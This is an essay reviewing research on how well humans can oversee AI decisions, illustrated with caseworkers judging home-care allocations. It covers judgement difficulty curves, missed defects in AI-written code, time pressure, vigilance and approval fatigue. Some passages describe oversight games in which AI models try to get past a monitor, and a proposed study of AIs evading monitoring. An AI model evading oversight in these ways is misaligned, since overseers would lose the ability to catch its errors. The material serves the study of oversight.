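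With this formula, P falls towards zero on very hard items. That suits questions with many possible answers, but a caseworker who approves or rejects a file can toss a coin and be right half the time. For two-way judgements the formula becomes:

P = 0.5 + 0.5 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

| Slope | θ − b | P, floor of zero | P, two-way judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 81% |
| a = 1 | −0.5 | 38% | 69% |
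| a = 10 | 0.5 | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| a = 10 | −0.5 | 0.7% | 50.3% |

With a slope of 1, a caseworker whose ability is half a unit below a file's difficulty does somewhat worse than one whose ability is half a unit above it. With a slope of 10, the first is guessing and the second is almost always right. A threshold is the limiting case of a gradient, because as the slope increases without limit, the curve becomes a step from chance to perfect judgement.

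A finite set of data therefore cannot prove that a threshold exists. It can show only that the slope is at least a certain steepness. If the floor in the formula is zero, success falls from 90% to 10% over a distance of about 4.4/a, where a is the slope. This distance is 4.4 units for a slope of 1 and 0.44 units for a slope of 10. A study whose files were one unit apart could therefore miss the steeper drop entirely.

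The 50% floor also assumes that nothing misleads the reviewer. If an AI's bad decisions look better than its good ones, she can score below chance, and neither formula allows for that.

### The 50% point is a convention

Researchers often sum up a curve with one point on it. METR, a research non-profit, does this for AI systems that write software. A system's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes with 50% probability, where length is the time a skilled person needs. GPT-4's time horizon is about four minutes, but this is not a sharp limit, because GPT-4 completes some longer tasks and fails some shorter ones.

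Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define a time horizon for any probability, and METR uses both 50% and 80%. Similarly, the National Academies appendix notes that psychologists often define a "threshold" as 76% correct when a person chooses between two options, and that other values are acceptable if researchers state them. In the two-way formula above, the 75% point is halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy.

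The flatter the curve, the more the choice of percentage matters, because the 50% and 80% points are farther apart. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate AI output on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work. They found that making a task ten times longer lowered the AI's success rate only from 60% to about 53%. At that slope, a system that succeeded half the time at one length would reach 80% only on tasks more than 100,000 times shorter, so its "limit" would depend almost entirely on which percentage the researcher picked.

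Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a "rising tide". They contrast it with a "crashing wave", a steep curve where a small improvement in AI suddenly lets it do a whole range of new tasks. Earlier research on software tasks had found a steep curve. The slopes Mertens and colleagues measured varied by occupation, and in about half of the job families they detected no decline with task length.

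These curves describe how well AI does the work, but they also depend on human judgement. If the workers missed more faults in longer output, the real quality would fall more steeply than the ratings do.

The scale matters as much as the percentage. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption, and their models predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's did. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

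A study of human reviewers could go wrong in the same way. If caseworkers' accuracy fell sharply between 10-page and 20-page files, it might be because the longer files mostly came from residents with complicated medical histories. The same results might show a steady decline if plotted against the number of conflicts in each file. Smoothly stretching the scale can make a steep fall gentle, but it can't remove a true jump.

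### All-or-nothing scoring creates cliffs

Suppose judging an allocation properly means getting 20 points right, such as whether the resident can bathe alone or whether a relative is really available. If a caseworker is right about each point 99% of the time, and her mistakes are independent, she gets all 20 right in 82% of files. At 95% per point, that falls to 36% of files, and at 90%, to 12%.

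For the same caseworker, an analyst who scored whole files would report a collapse from 82% to 12%, while one who counted points would report a slight decline, from an average of 19.8 points right per file to 18. If her mistakes tended to cluster in the same files, more files would be completely right and the whole-file score would fall less.

AI researchers have long argued about this effect. Some had reported "emergent abilities", which small language models lack and larger ones seem to acquire suddenly. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness usually comes from how the abilities are scored. They explained it with the calculation above. If a language model has to produce L correct symbols in a row, its score is roughly its accuracy per symbol raised to the power L.

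"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability can come from how the ability is measured, using arithmetic and models from the GPT-3 family. When an answer counted as right only if every digit was right, larger models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. When the same answers were scored by how far they were from the correct ones, improvement was smooth. Some small models had also seemed to have no ability because the tests were too short. A model right once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a hundred questions. With more questions, even the small models scored above chance.

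Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at claims about BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. One required an exact match with the answer, and the other gave credit only if the model gave the correct option the highest probability. The researchers also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported it, by choosing a suitable scoring rule.

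Others have replied that some jumps are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) looked at models partway through training and scored them by the probability they gave to the correct answer, a continuous measure. Performance on two large exams still began to rise only after the models' general prediction error fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in several continuous measures at once. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that an apparent jump is weak evidence for a real one when the scoring is all-or-nothing, but they did not show that all jumps are illusions.

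*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that a score must also be a meaningful measure of mastery of the task. In oversight, people sometimes need the all-or-nothing score. If a single wrong point can leave a resident without essential care, the county should worry that only 12% of files are completely right. If most mistakes change the allocation by a few minutes, the average score of 18 points is more informative. The whole-file score can show how often the county can rely on a review, but only the score per point shows whether the caseworker's ability has dropped suddenly.

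### Averages hide steps

Averaging results across people can make sharp thresholds look like a gradient. Suppose ten caseworkers each judge files perfectly up to a certain number of conflicts and guess after that. The first starts guessing at one conflict, the second at two, and so on up to ten. On files with one conflict, nine caseworkers are always right and one is right half the time, so average accuracy is 95%. It falls by five points with each further conflict until it reaches 50% at ten.

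A single caseworker who lost five points with each additional conflict, as in the earlier example, would produce the same graph. The average therefore cannot show whether each person's ability declines gradually or whether people have different thresholds.

Averaging over tasks has the same effect. Suppose an AI system succeeds in half of its attempts at one-hour tasks. It might have a 50% chance of completing each task, or it might always complete half of the tasks and never complete the others. A researcher can find out by having the system attempt each task four times. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, all four results would agree only 12.5% of the time. If the system always or never completed each task, they would agree every time.

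Nguyen and Fithian made this comparison with METR's data. If attempts had been independent, with success rates that depended only on the system and the length of the task, all of a system's attempts at a task should have had the same outcome in about 60% of cases. They had the same outcome in 83%. METR's smooth curves therefore average over many tasks that a given system nearly always completes or nearly always fails, which makes a smooth average poor evidence that performance on individual tasks is graded. The result does not establish a threshold in difficulty either, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in how hard they are for a particular system.

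For human reviewers, researchers can fix this by measuring each person separately, with many files at closely spaced levels of difficulty. Edakoth and colleagues showed each participant only three false matches at each level, so they had to pool people's answers to calculate sensitivity. A caseworker whose true accuracy is 75% will get all three files right about 42% of the time, but if she judges 100 files, her score will usually be within about nine percentage points of her true accuracy. That is a lot of work for one level of difficulty, and the files must all be different, because she would remember a repeated one. They must also be equally difficult, which is hard to arrange when experts disagree about what makes a choice difficult.

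Even a sudden drop in one person's results could reflect a loss of effort rather than a limit on ability. A caseworker who gives up on any file that looks too long would produce the same drop as one who cannot judge long files. Offering the caseworker more time or a reward for accuracy on those files could help show which explanation is right.

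## How does complexity affect human judgement, and for whom?

A home-care file can be hard to judge because it is long, because its facts affect one another, because it requires medical knowledge, or because it involves competing claims from different people. Extra time helps with some of these kinds of complexity much more than with others.

### Long files and tangled files

Length alone is the easiest kind of complexity to deal with. If a caseworker needs a minute to check each fact, a file with 40 facts takes her twice as long as a file with 20. If the facts are unrelated, and she has enough time and doesn't get tired, she should judge the last one about as well as the first. She could also split the file with a colleague. Length therefore mostly uses up the review budget, meaning the human time and money available to examine each decision.

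Files are harder to judge when the facts interact. An extra hour of help each morning is worth a lot to a man who cannot dress himself, but less if his daughter lives with him, unless she works early shifts. The caseworker cannot assess these facts one at a time, because each one changes how much the others matter.

In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and his colleagues tested how many interacting variables people can reason about at once. According to UQ News (2005), they gave 30 academics bar graphs showing interactions between variables and asked them to complete a written description of each graph. In a three-way interaction, the effect of one variable depends on two others. The academics were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and one said that "everything fell apart" at the four-way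 level. On five-way interactions, they did no better than chance.

This is about as close to a threshold as research on complexity gets. However, the number of variables can only go up in whole steps, so nobody can measure at close enough intervals to tell a sudden drop from a steep slope. Each added variable also doubles the number of combinations if every variable has two values, from 8 with three variables to 16 with four and 32 with five. The same results would look more gradual if plotted against the number of combinations.

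Halford's team also chose problems that people could not easily break into parts. But a caseworker can often evaluate a decision one part at a time. She might work out which mornings the daughter is at home, write that down, and only then consider the man's other needs. The experiment measured how much people can consider at once, which may be much less than they can evaluate when they have time and can take notes.

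### Specialist knowledge

Non-specialists do well at simple tasks such as labelling images, but *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that they cannot reliably tell whether an AI's health advice is clinically appropriate or its analysis of a geopolitical crisis is sound. If so, a nurse and an accountant who read the same home-care file have different evaluability frontiers. The nurse can reliably judge harder medical decisions than the accountant, who can probably judge harder financial ones.

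Experts also specialise more narrowly as tasks get harder, so there may be nobody who can confirm a whole answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) points out that experts can often still rule out a wrong answer in their own field. For example, a cardiologist who doesn't know what is wrong with a patient may be sure that it isn't a heart problem.

Such partial judgements are enough to estimate how often an AI is right. Suppose each question has four possible answers, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones, chosen at random. If the AI's answer is right, no specialist rules it out. If it is wrong, the specialist happens to rule it out a third of the time. So if specialists rule out 10% of the AI's answers, about 30% of its answers are wrong. With K possible answers:

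accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share of answers ruled out

The method works only for questions with one right answer, so the county could use it to check the AI's medical conclusions, but not its choice between the widow and the man whose daughter cares for him.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the detection of defects in AI-written code can vary with the person and the task. In the study, 36 people used an AI coding agent to write short Python functions. Each person did six tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, visibly broken in another and silently defective in the third. Visibly broken code failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. Silently defective code passed the checks but violated one of the written requirements. The researchers had told everyone that the checks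 covered only basic functionality. To find a silent defect, a participant had to read the code closely, think through the requirements or try a well-chosen example.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures but found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). That rate varied widely between tasks.

| What the function had to do | Silent defects caught | Average confidence (out of 5) | Average time (minutes) |
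|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | 8% | 4.08 | 8.7 |
| Record attendance | 25% | 4.08 | 7.3 |
| Report the status of equipment | 33% | 4.00 | 7.9 |
| Order a waiting list | 45% | 4.27 | 6.4 |
| Merge duplicate tags | 50% | 3.83 | 10.1 |
| Total members' charges | 75% | 4.50 | 6.1 |

Each task involved a single short function, so length is unlikely to explain the differences. In the easiest task, the code ignored refunds, and most people know what a refund should do to a bill. In the hardest, the code used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so it merged back-to-back classes when it should have merged only overlapping ones. To catch the problem, a participant had to think of testing two classes where one ended exactly when the other began, and only one participant in twelve caught it.

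Participants' confidence hardly changed from task to task. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so most misses were silent failures. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a somewhat better guide to whether they had caught the defect, averaging 4.1 out of 5 when they had and 3.5 when they had not. They also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

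More skilled programmers caught more of the silent defects. Beginners caught 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact rates are uncertain. Experience with AI agents did not predict success.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory checks on the code, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced any evidence that could have exposed the defect. In five, the participant had the evidence but misread it. In the remaining four, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

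Participants probably missed some defects early on because they did not expect a problem, not because they lacked the ability to find one. After the first round, the researchers showed them how their code had performed, and the share of silent defects they caught rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may also have helped. Suspicion may fade quickly. Participants caught half of the silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (across six people) when a correct task came in between.

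A larger experiment found no effect of skill. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge assertions, which are short code statements of conditions that a program's result must meet. Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. This hit rate of 49% and false alarm rate of 26% give a d′ of about 0.6, compared with 1.7 for the discerning caseworker in the earlier example. The programmers were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

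Neither programming experience nor expertise in Python predicted who would do well. The incorrect assertions were slightly more complex by one standard measure, which counts the possible paths through the code, but this did not explain why people judged them less accurately. It seemed to matter more whether people could compare an assertion with the program's written description clause by clause. For one program, 92% of participants accepted the correct assertion, but the incorrect one looked right and only 10% rejected it, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

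The two studies' findings on skill may differ because their participants did different tasks. Dissanayake and colleagues had participants choose and run their own tests, while Kaufman and colleagues had theirs read short assertions in an online survey. Knowing what could go wrong is probably more useful when a reviewer has to come up with her own tests. If so, experienced caseworkers would help the county more with noticing what a file leaves out than with checking a proposal against a written rule.

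There is weaker evidence that overconfidence grows with complexity. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues, 2025) compared how often people believed an AI's solutions with how often the solutions were correct. The gap widened on more complex problems and reached 81 percentage points. But the study had 23 participants, all from one campus community, and ran no statistical tests.

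### The gap between the judge and the AI

People sometimes judge an AI well because they have knowledge it lacks. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that this advantage shrinks as models improve. How well people judge then depends on the capability gap, the difference in skill between an AI system and whoever judges it.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the effect of this gap by having AI models play games against each other. In each game, one side tries to get past oversight and the other tries to stop it. The researchers gave every model Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. An overseer's chance of winning depends only on how far its rating is below its opponent's:

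P = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time. One 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9%. This is the item-response curve from the previous section with different units. The researchers assumed this smooth curve when they calculated the ratings, so their results are not evidence that oversight declines gradually rather than failing suddenly.

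Engels and colleagues relate a model's rating in a particular game to its general ability with a curve they call a "Double ReLU", which is flat, then rises in a straight line, then is flat again. They first tested it on a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Below some level of general ability, models play badly and small improvements make no difference. Above that level, more capable models play better, until they work out the winning strategy, which is to bring the total to 1, 6, 11 or 16 whenever possible. After that, more ability doesn't help.

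The steeper the middle part of the curve, the more a gap in general ability matters. If each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game, an overseer 400 points behind in general ability wins 9% of the time. If it adds only half a point, the gap in the game shrinks to 200 points and the overseer wins 24% of the time. The curve has corners but no jumps, so an overseer near the bottom would stop benefiting from small gains in general ability, but it would not suddenly lose its skill.

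The two sides of a game can also improve at different rates as models become more capable. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them. More capable models were better at both hiding and detecting, but detection improved faster. In Debate, two models argued for opposite answers to a question and a third judged which was right. Greater capability did not help debaters win more often, but it helped judges choose the right answer on three of the four sets of questions. It hardly helped them on the fourth. An overseer's chance of success therefore depends on the task as well as the size of the capability gap.

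Engels and colleagues also estimated how often oversight would succeed if trusted models checked stronger ones in a chain, up to a total gap of 400 points. The estimated success rates were 51.7% for Debate (guessing gives 50%), 13.5% for Mafia, and 10.0% and 9.4% for two other games.

All the judges in these games were AI models standing in for people. Nobody has measured the same curves for human judges. Developers can replace a model that judges badly with a more capable one, but a caseworker's unaided ability changes slowly. If she started level with an AI and it gained 400 points while she gained none, her chance of winning under the formula would fall from 50% to 9%.

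### Experts who disagree

Research proposals are hard to judge even for people with the relevant knowledge, because nobody can look up whether a project is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score 135 proposals written by an AI model. One proposal was to test whether an AI gets better at evading its monitoring system when it can observe that system. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

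At first, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, researchers from the other pair agreed only 53% of the time, compared with about 50% for random answers. Discussion helped only when the researcher was also strongly confident, raising agreement to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only strongly confident judgements where the two scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. They estimate that other researchers agree 77% of the time on the remaining 92 pairs of proposals. A stricter method, which uses only researchers who scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of those pairs. The best AI model, Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time.

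The 77% does not describe expert judgement of research proposals in general, because the filtering removed most of the close calls. The 53% agreement is possible even if each researcher does better than chance. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it 62% of the time, two researchers will both be right in 38% of cases and both wrong in 14%, so they will agree about 53% of the time. By the same calculation, 68% agreement would mean that each is right 80% of the time. This calculation overstates accuracy, however, if researchers share the same mistakes.

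A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers who scored proposals in *TASTE* had too little time to form a considered opinion. They had 90 minutes to score three proposals for each of five questions and another 60 minutes for discussion, an average of ten minutes per proposal including discussion. More time might have resolved some of the disagreement, but the study did not vary the time.

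The recorded discussions give some idea of what more time could fix. Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort the reasons for disagreement:

| Reason | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| The researchers expected different results, for example from a technique | 23% |
| They weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One did not know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
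| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

Careful reading would presumably remove most of the misreadings, and a literature search would help with the earlier work. An experiment could show who was right about a technique, but somebody would have to pay for it first. Even so, two researchers could read everything, agree on every prediction and still disagree about how much novelty matters. Similarly, caseworkers can agree on a widow's risk of falling and disagree about how much weight to give it.

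### Competing considerations

The best evidence on trade-offs comes from *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024), in which participants chose between two phone plans for a customer whose data use they knew. The plans had two to four kinds of charge, such as a monthly fee and a price for data. One plan was always cheaper overall, so the researchers could tell who had chosen wrongly. They also repeated some choices to see whether people gave the same answer twice.

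Their theory is that a choice is hard when large advantages and disadvantages nearly cancel out. They measure this by dividing the overall difference between two options by the sum of the separate differences. The lower the ratio, the harder the choice should be. Suppose one plan costs $10 less for data and $1 more in fees than its rival, saving $9 overall. The separate differences add up to $11, so the ratio is 9/11, or 0.82. Another plan costs $50 less for data and $41 more in fees. It also saves $9, but its ratio is 9/91, or 0.10.

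The results fit the theory. When one plan was better in nearly every way, people contradicted themselves about 5% of the time. This rate more than quadrupled as the trade-offs became sharper. People also chose the wrong plan more often, took longer and felt less sure. The amount of money at stake did not explain the pattern, so people were not just being careless when the plans cost nearly the same.

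Shubatt and Yang found similar patterns when people chose between lotteries and between payments at different times. These choices are closer to value-laden ones, because how much risk or delay to accept is partly up to the person. On average, inconsistency rose gradually, although averages over many people can hide sharp limits in individuals. Jonker, Donkers and colleagues report in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity* that people answering health surveys choose more consistently when the options are the same in some respects, which leaves fewer differences to weigh.

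There is very little evidence of this kind about moral or policy decisions. The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues comes closest. Its participants contradicted themselves more often when the features were evenly split between two patients, much as people did with phone plans. But it measured only whether people were consistent, and a person can be consistently unfair. The study also used the same eight features for every pair of patients, so it does not show what happens as the number of considerations grows. A proper test would add competing claims one at a time and ask people to separate defensible decisions from indefensible ones, but such studies are hard to find.

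Some of the findings from factual tasks probably carry over anyway. Caseworkers are likely to become less consistent as trade-offs get sharper, since people did so in tasks about lotteries and delayed payments as well as phone bills. Considering several interacting facts together should be just as hard when they concern an old man's mornings as when they concern statistics. Most value-laden choices also depend on facts that a reviewer can get wrong, such as whether the daughter is really at home.

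The county cannot use a programmer's 61% miss rate for silent defects to estimate how many unfair allocations a caseworker would miss. It is also unclear whether expertise helps as much with values as with facts. A geriatrician knows more than a caseworker about how a broken hip affects an 88-year-old woman, but may be no better at weighing that harm against a daughter's lost wages.

Caseworkers may have more warning of a possible mistake when the difficulty lies in the trade-off. Shubatt and Yang's participants felt less certain as their choices became harder, whereas the programmers were about as confident when they missed an error as when they caught it. A caseworker who hesitates between the widow and the man with the daughter can ask a colleague or take another day. But if the widow's file leaves out a recent stroke, the caseworker may approve the wrong number of hours without hesitating.

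## What happens when decisions come too fast or in too great a number?

A caseworker can take another day over a hard trade-off only if the decision can wait. Some automated decisions take effect before anyone could read them, and others arrive in such numbers that a reviewer has seconds for each. Hiring more reviewers helps when there are too many decisions, but not when a decision takes effect too quickly, which is why Shlegeris treats throughput and latency as separate problems.

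### Accuracy rises with time

In 1911 the psychologist Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and found that their accuracy was related to how long they took to answer. People who answer faster generally make more mistakes, a pattern psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. Heitz (2014) notes in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* that it also holds for monkeys, bumblebees and house-hunting ants. The standard explanation is that people gather evidence until they have enough to commit to an answer. When hurried, they settle for less evidence, so random noise is more likely to mislead them.

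Researchers measure the trade-off by setting several deadlines and plotting sensitivity against time. The typical curve has three parts, according to *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task*. People perform at chance for a short initial period, then improve steeply, then reach a ceiling. *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* gives the usual equation:

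d′ = λ × (1 − exp(−β(t − δ))) when t is greater than δ, and zero otherwise

Here t is the time taken, δ is the initial period when performance is at chance, β is the rate of improvement and λ is the ceiling on sensitivity. Suppose δ is 0.3 seconds, β is 4 per second and λ is 2. Sensitivity is zero at 0.3 seconds, 0.66 at 0.4 seconds, 1.73 at 0.8 seconds and 1.96 at 1.3 seconds. The curve has a corner at δ but no jump. Extra time helps a lot just after the corner and very little later.

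People can differ in one part of the curve but not the others. Heitz and Engle gave people between 200 and 700 milliseconds to name the middle letter in a row such as HHSHH. People with high and low working memory both started at chance and reached about the same maximum accuracy, but those with high working memory reached it faster. More time can let a slower person catch up on a task like this, but it would not close the gap between two caseworkers who differed in maximum accuracy.

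People do guess when deadlines are very tight, but Heitz concludes that guessing cannot fully explain the smooth curve. Guessing could produce such a curve through averaging. Suppose a person either guesses after 0.2 seconds or works out the answer perfectly in 0.6 seconds. If she does each half the time, she averages 75% accuracy at 0.4 seconds, although she never gives a half-informed answer. To test this explanation, Swensson asked people which of two rectangles was longer and then set aside the answers that looked like guesses. Accuracy in the remaining answers still varied with time when the rectangles were hard to tell apart. Reed prevented fast guesses by letting people answer only on a signal, and also found that accuracy varied with time.

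This is better evidence for a gradient than anything in the research on complexity, though nearly all of it comes from simple judgements that take less than a second. Dillon, Chow and colleagues (2014), in *The structure-sensitivity of memory access*, used the same kind of curve to study reading. Mandarin speakers took longer to process a sentence when its word for "self" referred to someone in a more distant clause. Reading a sentence is closer to a caseworker's job than comparing lines is, but it is still very different from reading a case file.

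### Faster than anyone can react

The best case for a sharp limit comes from the stock market. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched price records from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes in individual stocks. They counted an event when a price moved at least ten times in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8%, all in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 events, some lasting only 25 milliseconds. They published a later version in *Scientific Reports* in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*.

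They compared these durations with two human reaction times. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. In many activities, people need at least about one second to notice a cue and physically respond.

The distribution of event sizes changed in the same range. The sizes of events that lasted more than a second closely followed a power law, in which larger events are rarer by a predictable amount. This pattern quickly broke down as the researchers included shorter events, starting at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. About ten times as many events lasted 100–200 milliseconds as lasted 900–1,000. Johnson and colleagues interpret this as an abrupt transition from a market of people and machines to one where only machines act.

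Their model explains why the second kind of market might be less stable. Traders choose among 2^(m+1) strategies that respond to the last m price movements. Very fast programs have to be simple, so m is small. If m is 3, there are 16 strategies, and 100 traders must often use the same one and buy or sell together. If m is 9, there are 1,024 strategies and such crowding is rare. In the model, large price swings become common once traders outnumber strategies.

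Later evidence casts doubt on that explanation. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) compares 100 heavily traded US stocks in 2014 and another 100 in 2021 with earlier results from 2007 and 2008. By 2021 machines did nearly all the trading, but the events followed much the same pattern in every period. The gap between buying and selling prices usually widened beforehand, and the largest jumps tended to come after little trading. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a brief shortage of buy and sell orders, and that it doesn't matter whether people or machines withdraw them. But they counted only events shorter than 1.5 or 2 seconds, so they did not test whether anything changes at the limit of human reaction time.

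Whatever causes these crashes, nobody can step in during one that lasts 25 milliseconds, and neither training nor pay will shorten human reaction time much. But people can still judge the crash afterwards. A trader who studies the record the next morning may see at once that nothing justified the fall. She can also act in advance, for example by supporting a rule that halts trading after a large drop. She then has to judge the rule instead of each trade, and she can take months to do it.

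Home care rarely moves that fast, but if the AI cut a resident's hours at midnight and the carer did not arrive at seven, a caseworker who started at nine would be too late to prevent the missed visit. The county could prevent this by delaying every cut for three days, but the delay would not make her more accurate if she had no time to read the files.

### Judging AI advice against the clock

A hurried reviewer can take the obvious shortcut of accepting an AI's recommendation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when experts do this. In the study, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later, they repeated the estimates with an AI's prediction in view. Both times, they worked under time pressure on half of the images.

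The researchers measured reliance by how far each expert moved from her original estimate towards the AI's, as a fraction of the gap between them. If she first said 20%, the AI said 40% and she settled on 30%, her reliance was 0.5. A score of 0 meant she ignored the AI, and 1 meant she adopted its answer. Average reliance rose modestly, from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. In this example, that would raise the final answer from 29.6% to 30.8%.

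The AI improved the experts' estimates overall and offset some of the harm from time pressure. But in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right on her own followed the AI to a wrong answer. Time pressure moved these wrong answers further from the truth but did not make the reversals more frequent. If every expert completed all 20 images, there were only about 40 reversals, so the comparison between those made with and without time pressure is based on few cases.

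The way Rosbach and colleagues counted reversals also creates a sharp threshold. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because laboratories need at least that share of tumour cells for one kind of DNA test. An expert who moved from 26% to 24% could therefore go from right to wrong, while one who moved from 60% to 40% could not. The cutoff matters to patients, but the distance from the true figure better measures how much the expert's judgement changed.

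Other experiments on time pressure give mixed results. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one study in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that the best form of assistance depends on the time available. Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's recommendation at the start were significantly faster than those who saw it only after making an initial decision. Overreliance rose marginally in the second group, but the researchers caution that this probably depended on how they divided the time between the two steps. The idea that time pressure increases reliance was familiar enough for *Offloading Score* (2026) to use it to check a new measure of reliance. Programmers had either one hour or four to build a web application, and the researchers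 reasoned that a valid measure should show more reliance on AI in the one-hour group.

None of these experiments identifies a deadline at which judgement suddenly fails, but most compared only two time limits, which is too few to tell a threshold from a gradual decline. They do suggest that a hurried reviewer's mistakes become less independent of the AI's. A caseworker who relies on the AI under pressure will tend to approve the allocations it got wrong, whereas one who guesses will make some errors the AI did not, but may reject a bad allocation by luck.

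### Rare errors and long shifts

Having many decisions to review can make a reviewer less accurate even when she has enough time for each. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, set in early and then levelled off, so it doesn't suggest that a reviewer fails completely after a certain number of hours.

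The rarity of errors has a separate effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage.

| Share of images with a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

The tools were no harder to see in the last condition, but people had learned to expect nothing and gave up sooner. In a second series of experiments in 2007, Wolfe and his colleagues found that rarity changed people's willingness to report a target, not their sensitivity. The searchers resembled the caseworker in the earlier example who is discerning but reluctant to reject, and could catch more bad allocations if she lowered her standard of proof. A manager who looked only at the errors she missed would wrongly conclude that she could no longer recognise them.

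Expecting few errors may also make reviewers check less. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a simulation in which prompts told reviewers how often an AI drafter made mistakes. When the prompt gave a rate of 3% but the true rate was 30%, 29 of 40 reviews included no lookup, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. When the prompt gave the true rate, every review included a lookup and no wrong figure reached the client. The simulation isolates the effect of a false belief about reliability, and is not evidence about tired or bored people. People could get the same false belief from a sales brochure or a long run of good decisions.

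Employers can try to pay reviewers for more attention, but this gets harder as AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's research on this problem, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. When errors are rare, a reviewer spends nearly all her effort checking correct outputs, so keeping her vigilant costs more. Suppose a caseworker values the effort of a thorough check at $5, the check always finds an error if there is one, and she earns a bonus only when it does. To make checking worthwhile, the bonus must be at least $50 if one allocation in ten is bad, and at least $5,000 if one in a thousand is.

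Bastani and Cachon point out that an organisation might therefore rationally prefer a less reliable AI, or drop human review and accept occasional failures. They also argue that an AI with predictable weaknesses is easier to oversee than one that fails rarely and at random. If the county's AI made mistakes only for residents who had just left hospital, caseworkers could concentrate on those files. The argument is about incentives, so it does not imply that anyone becomes worse at recognising a bad allocation.

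### Approval fatigue

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, often stop to ask permission. A coding agent may ask before it edits a file, runs a command or installs a program. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users also usually want the agent to finish the task, which gives them a reason to approve its requests.

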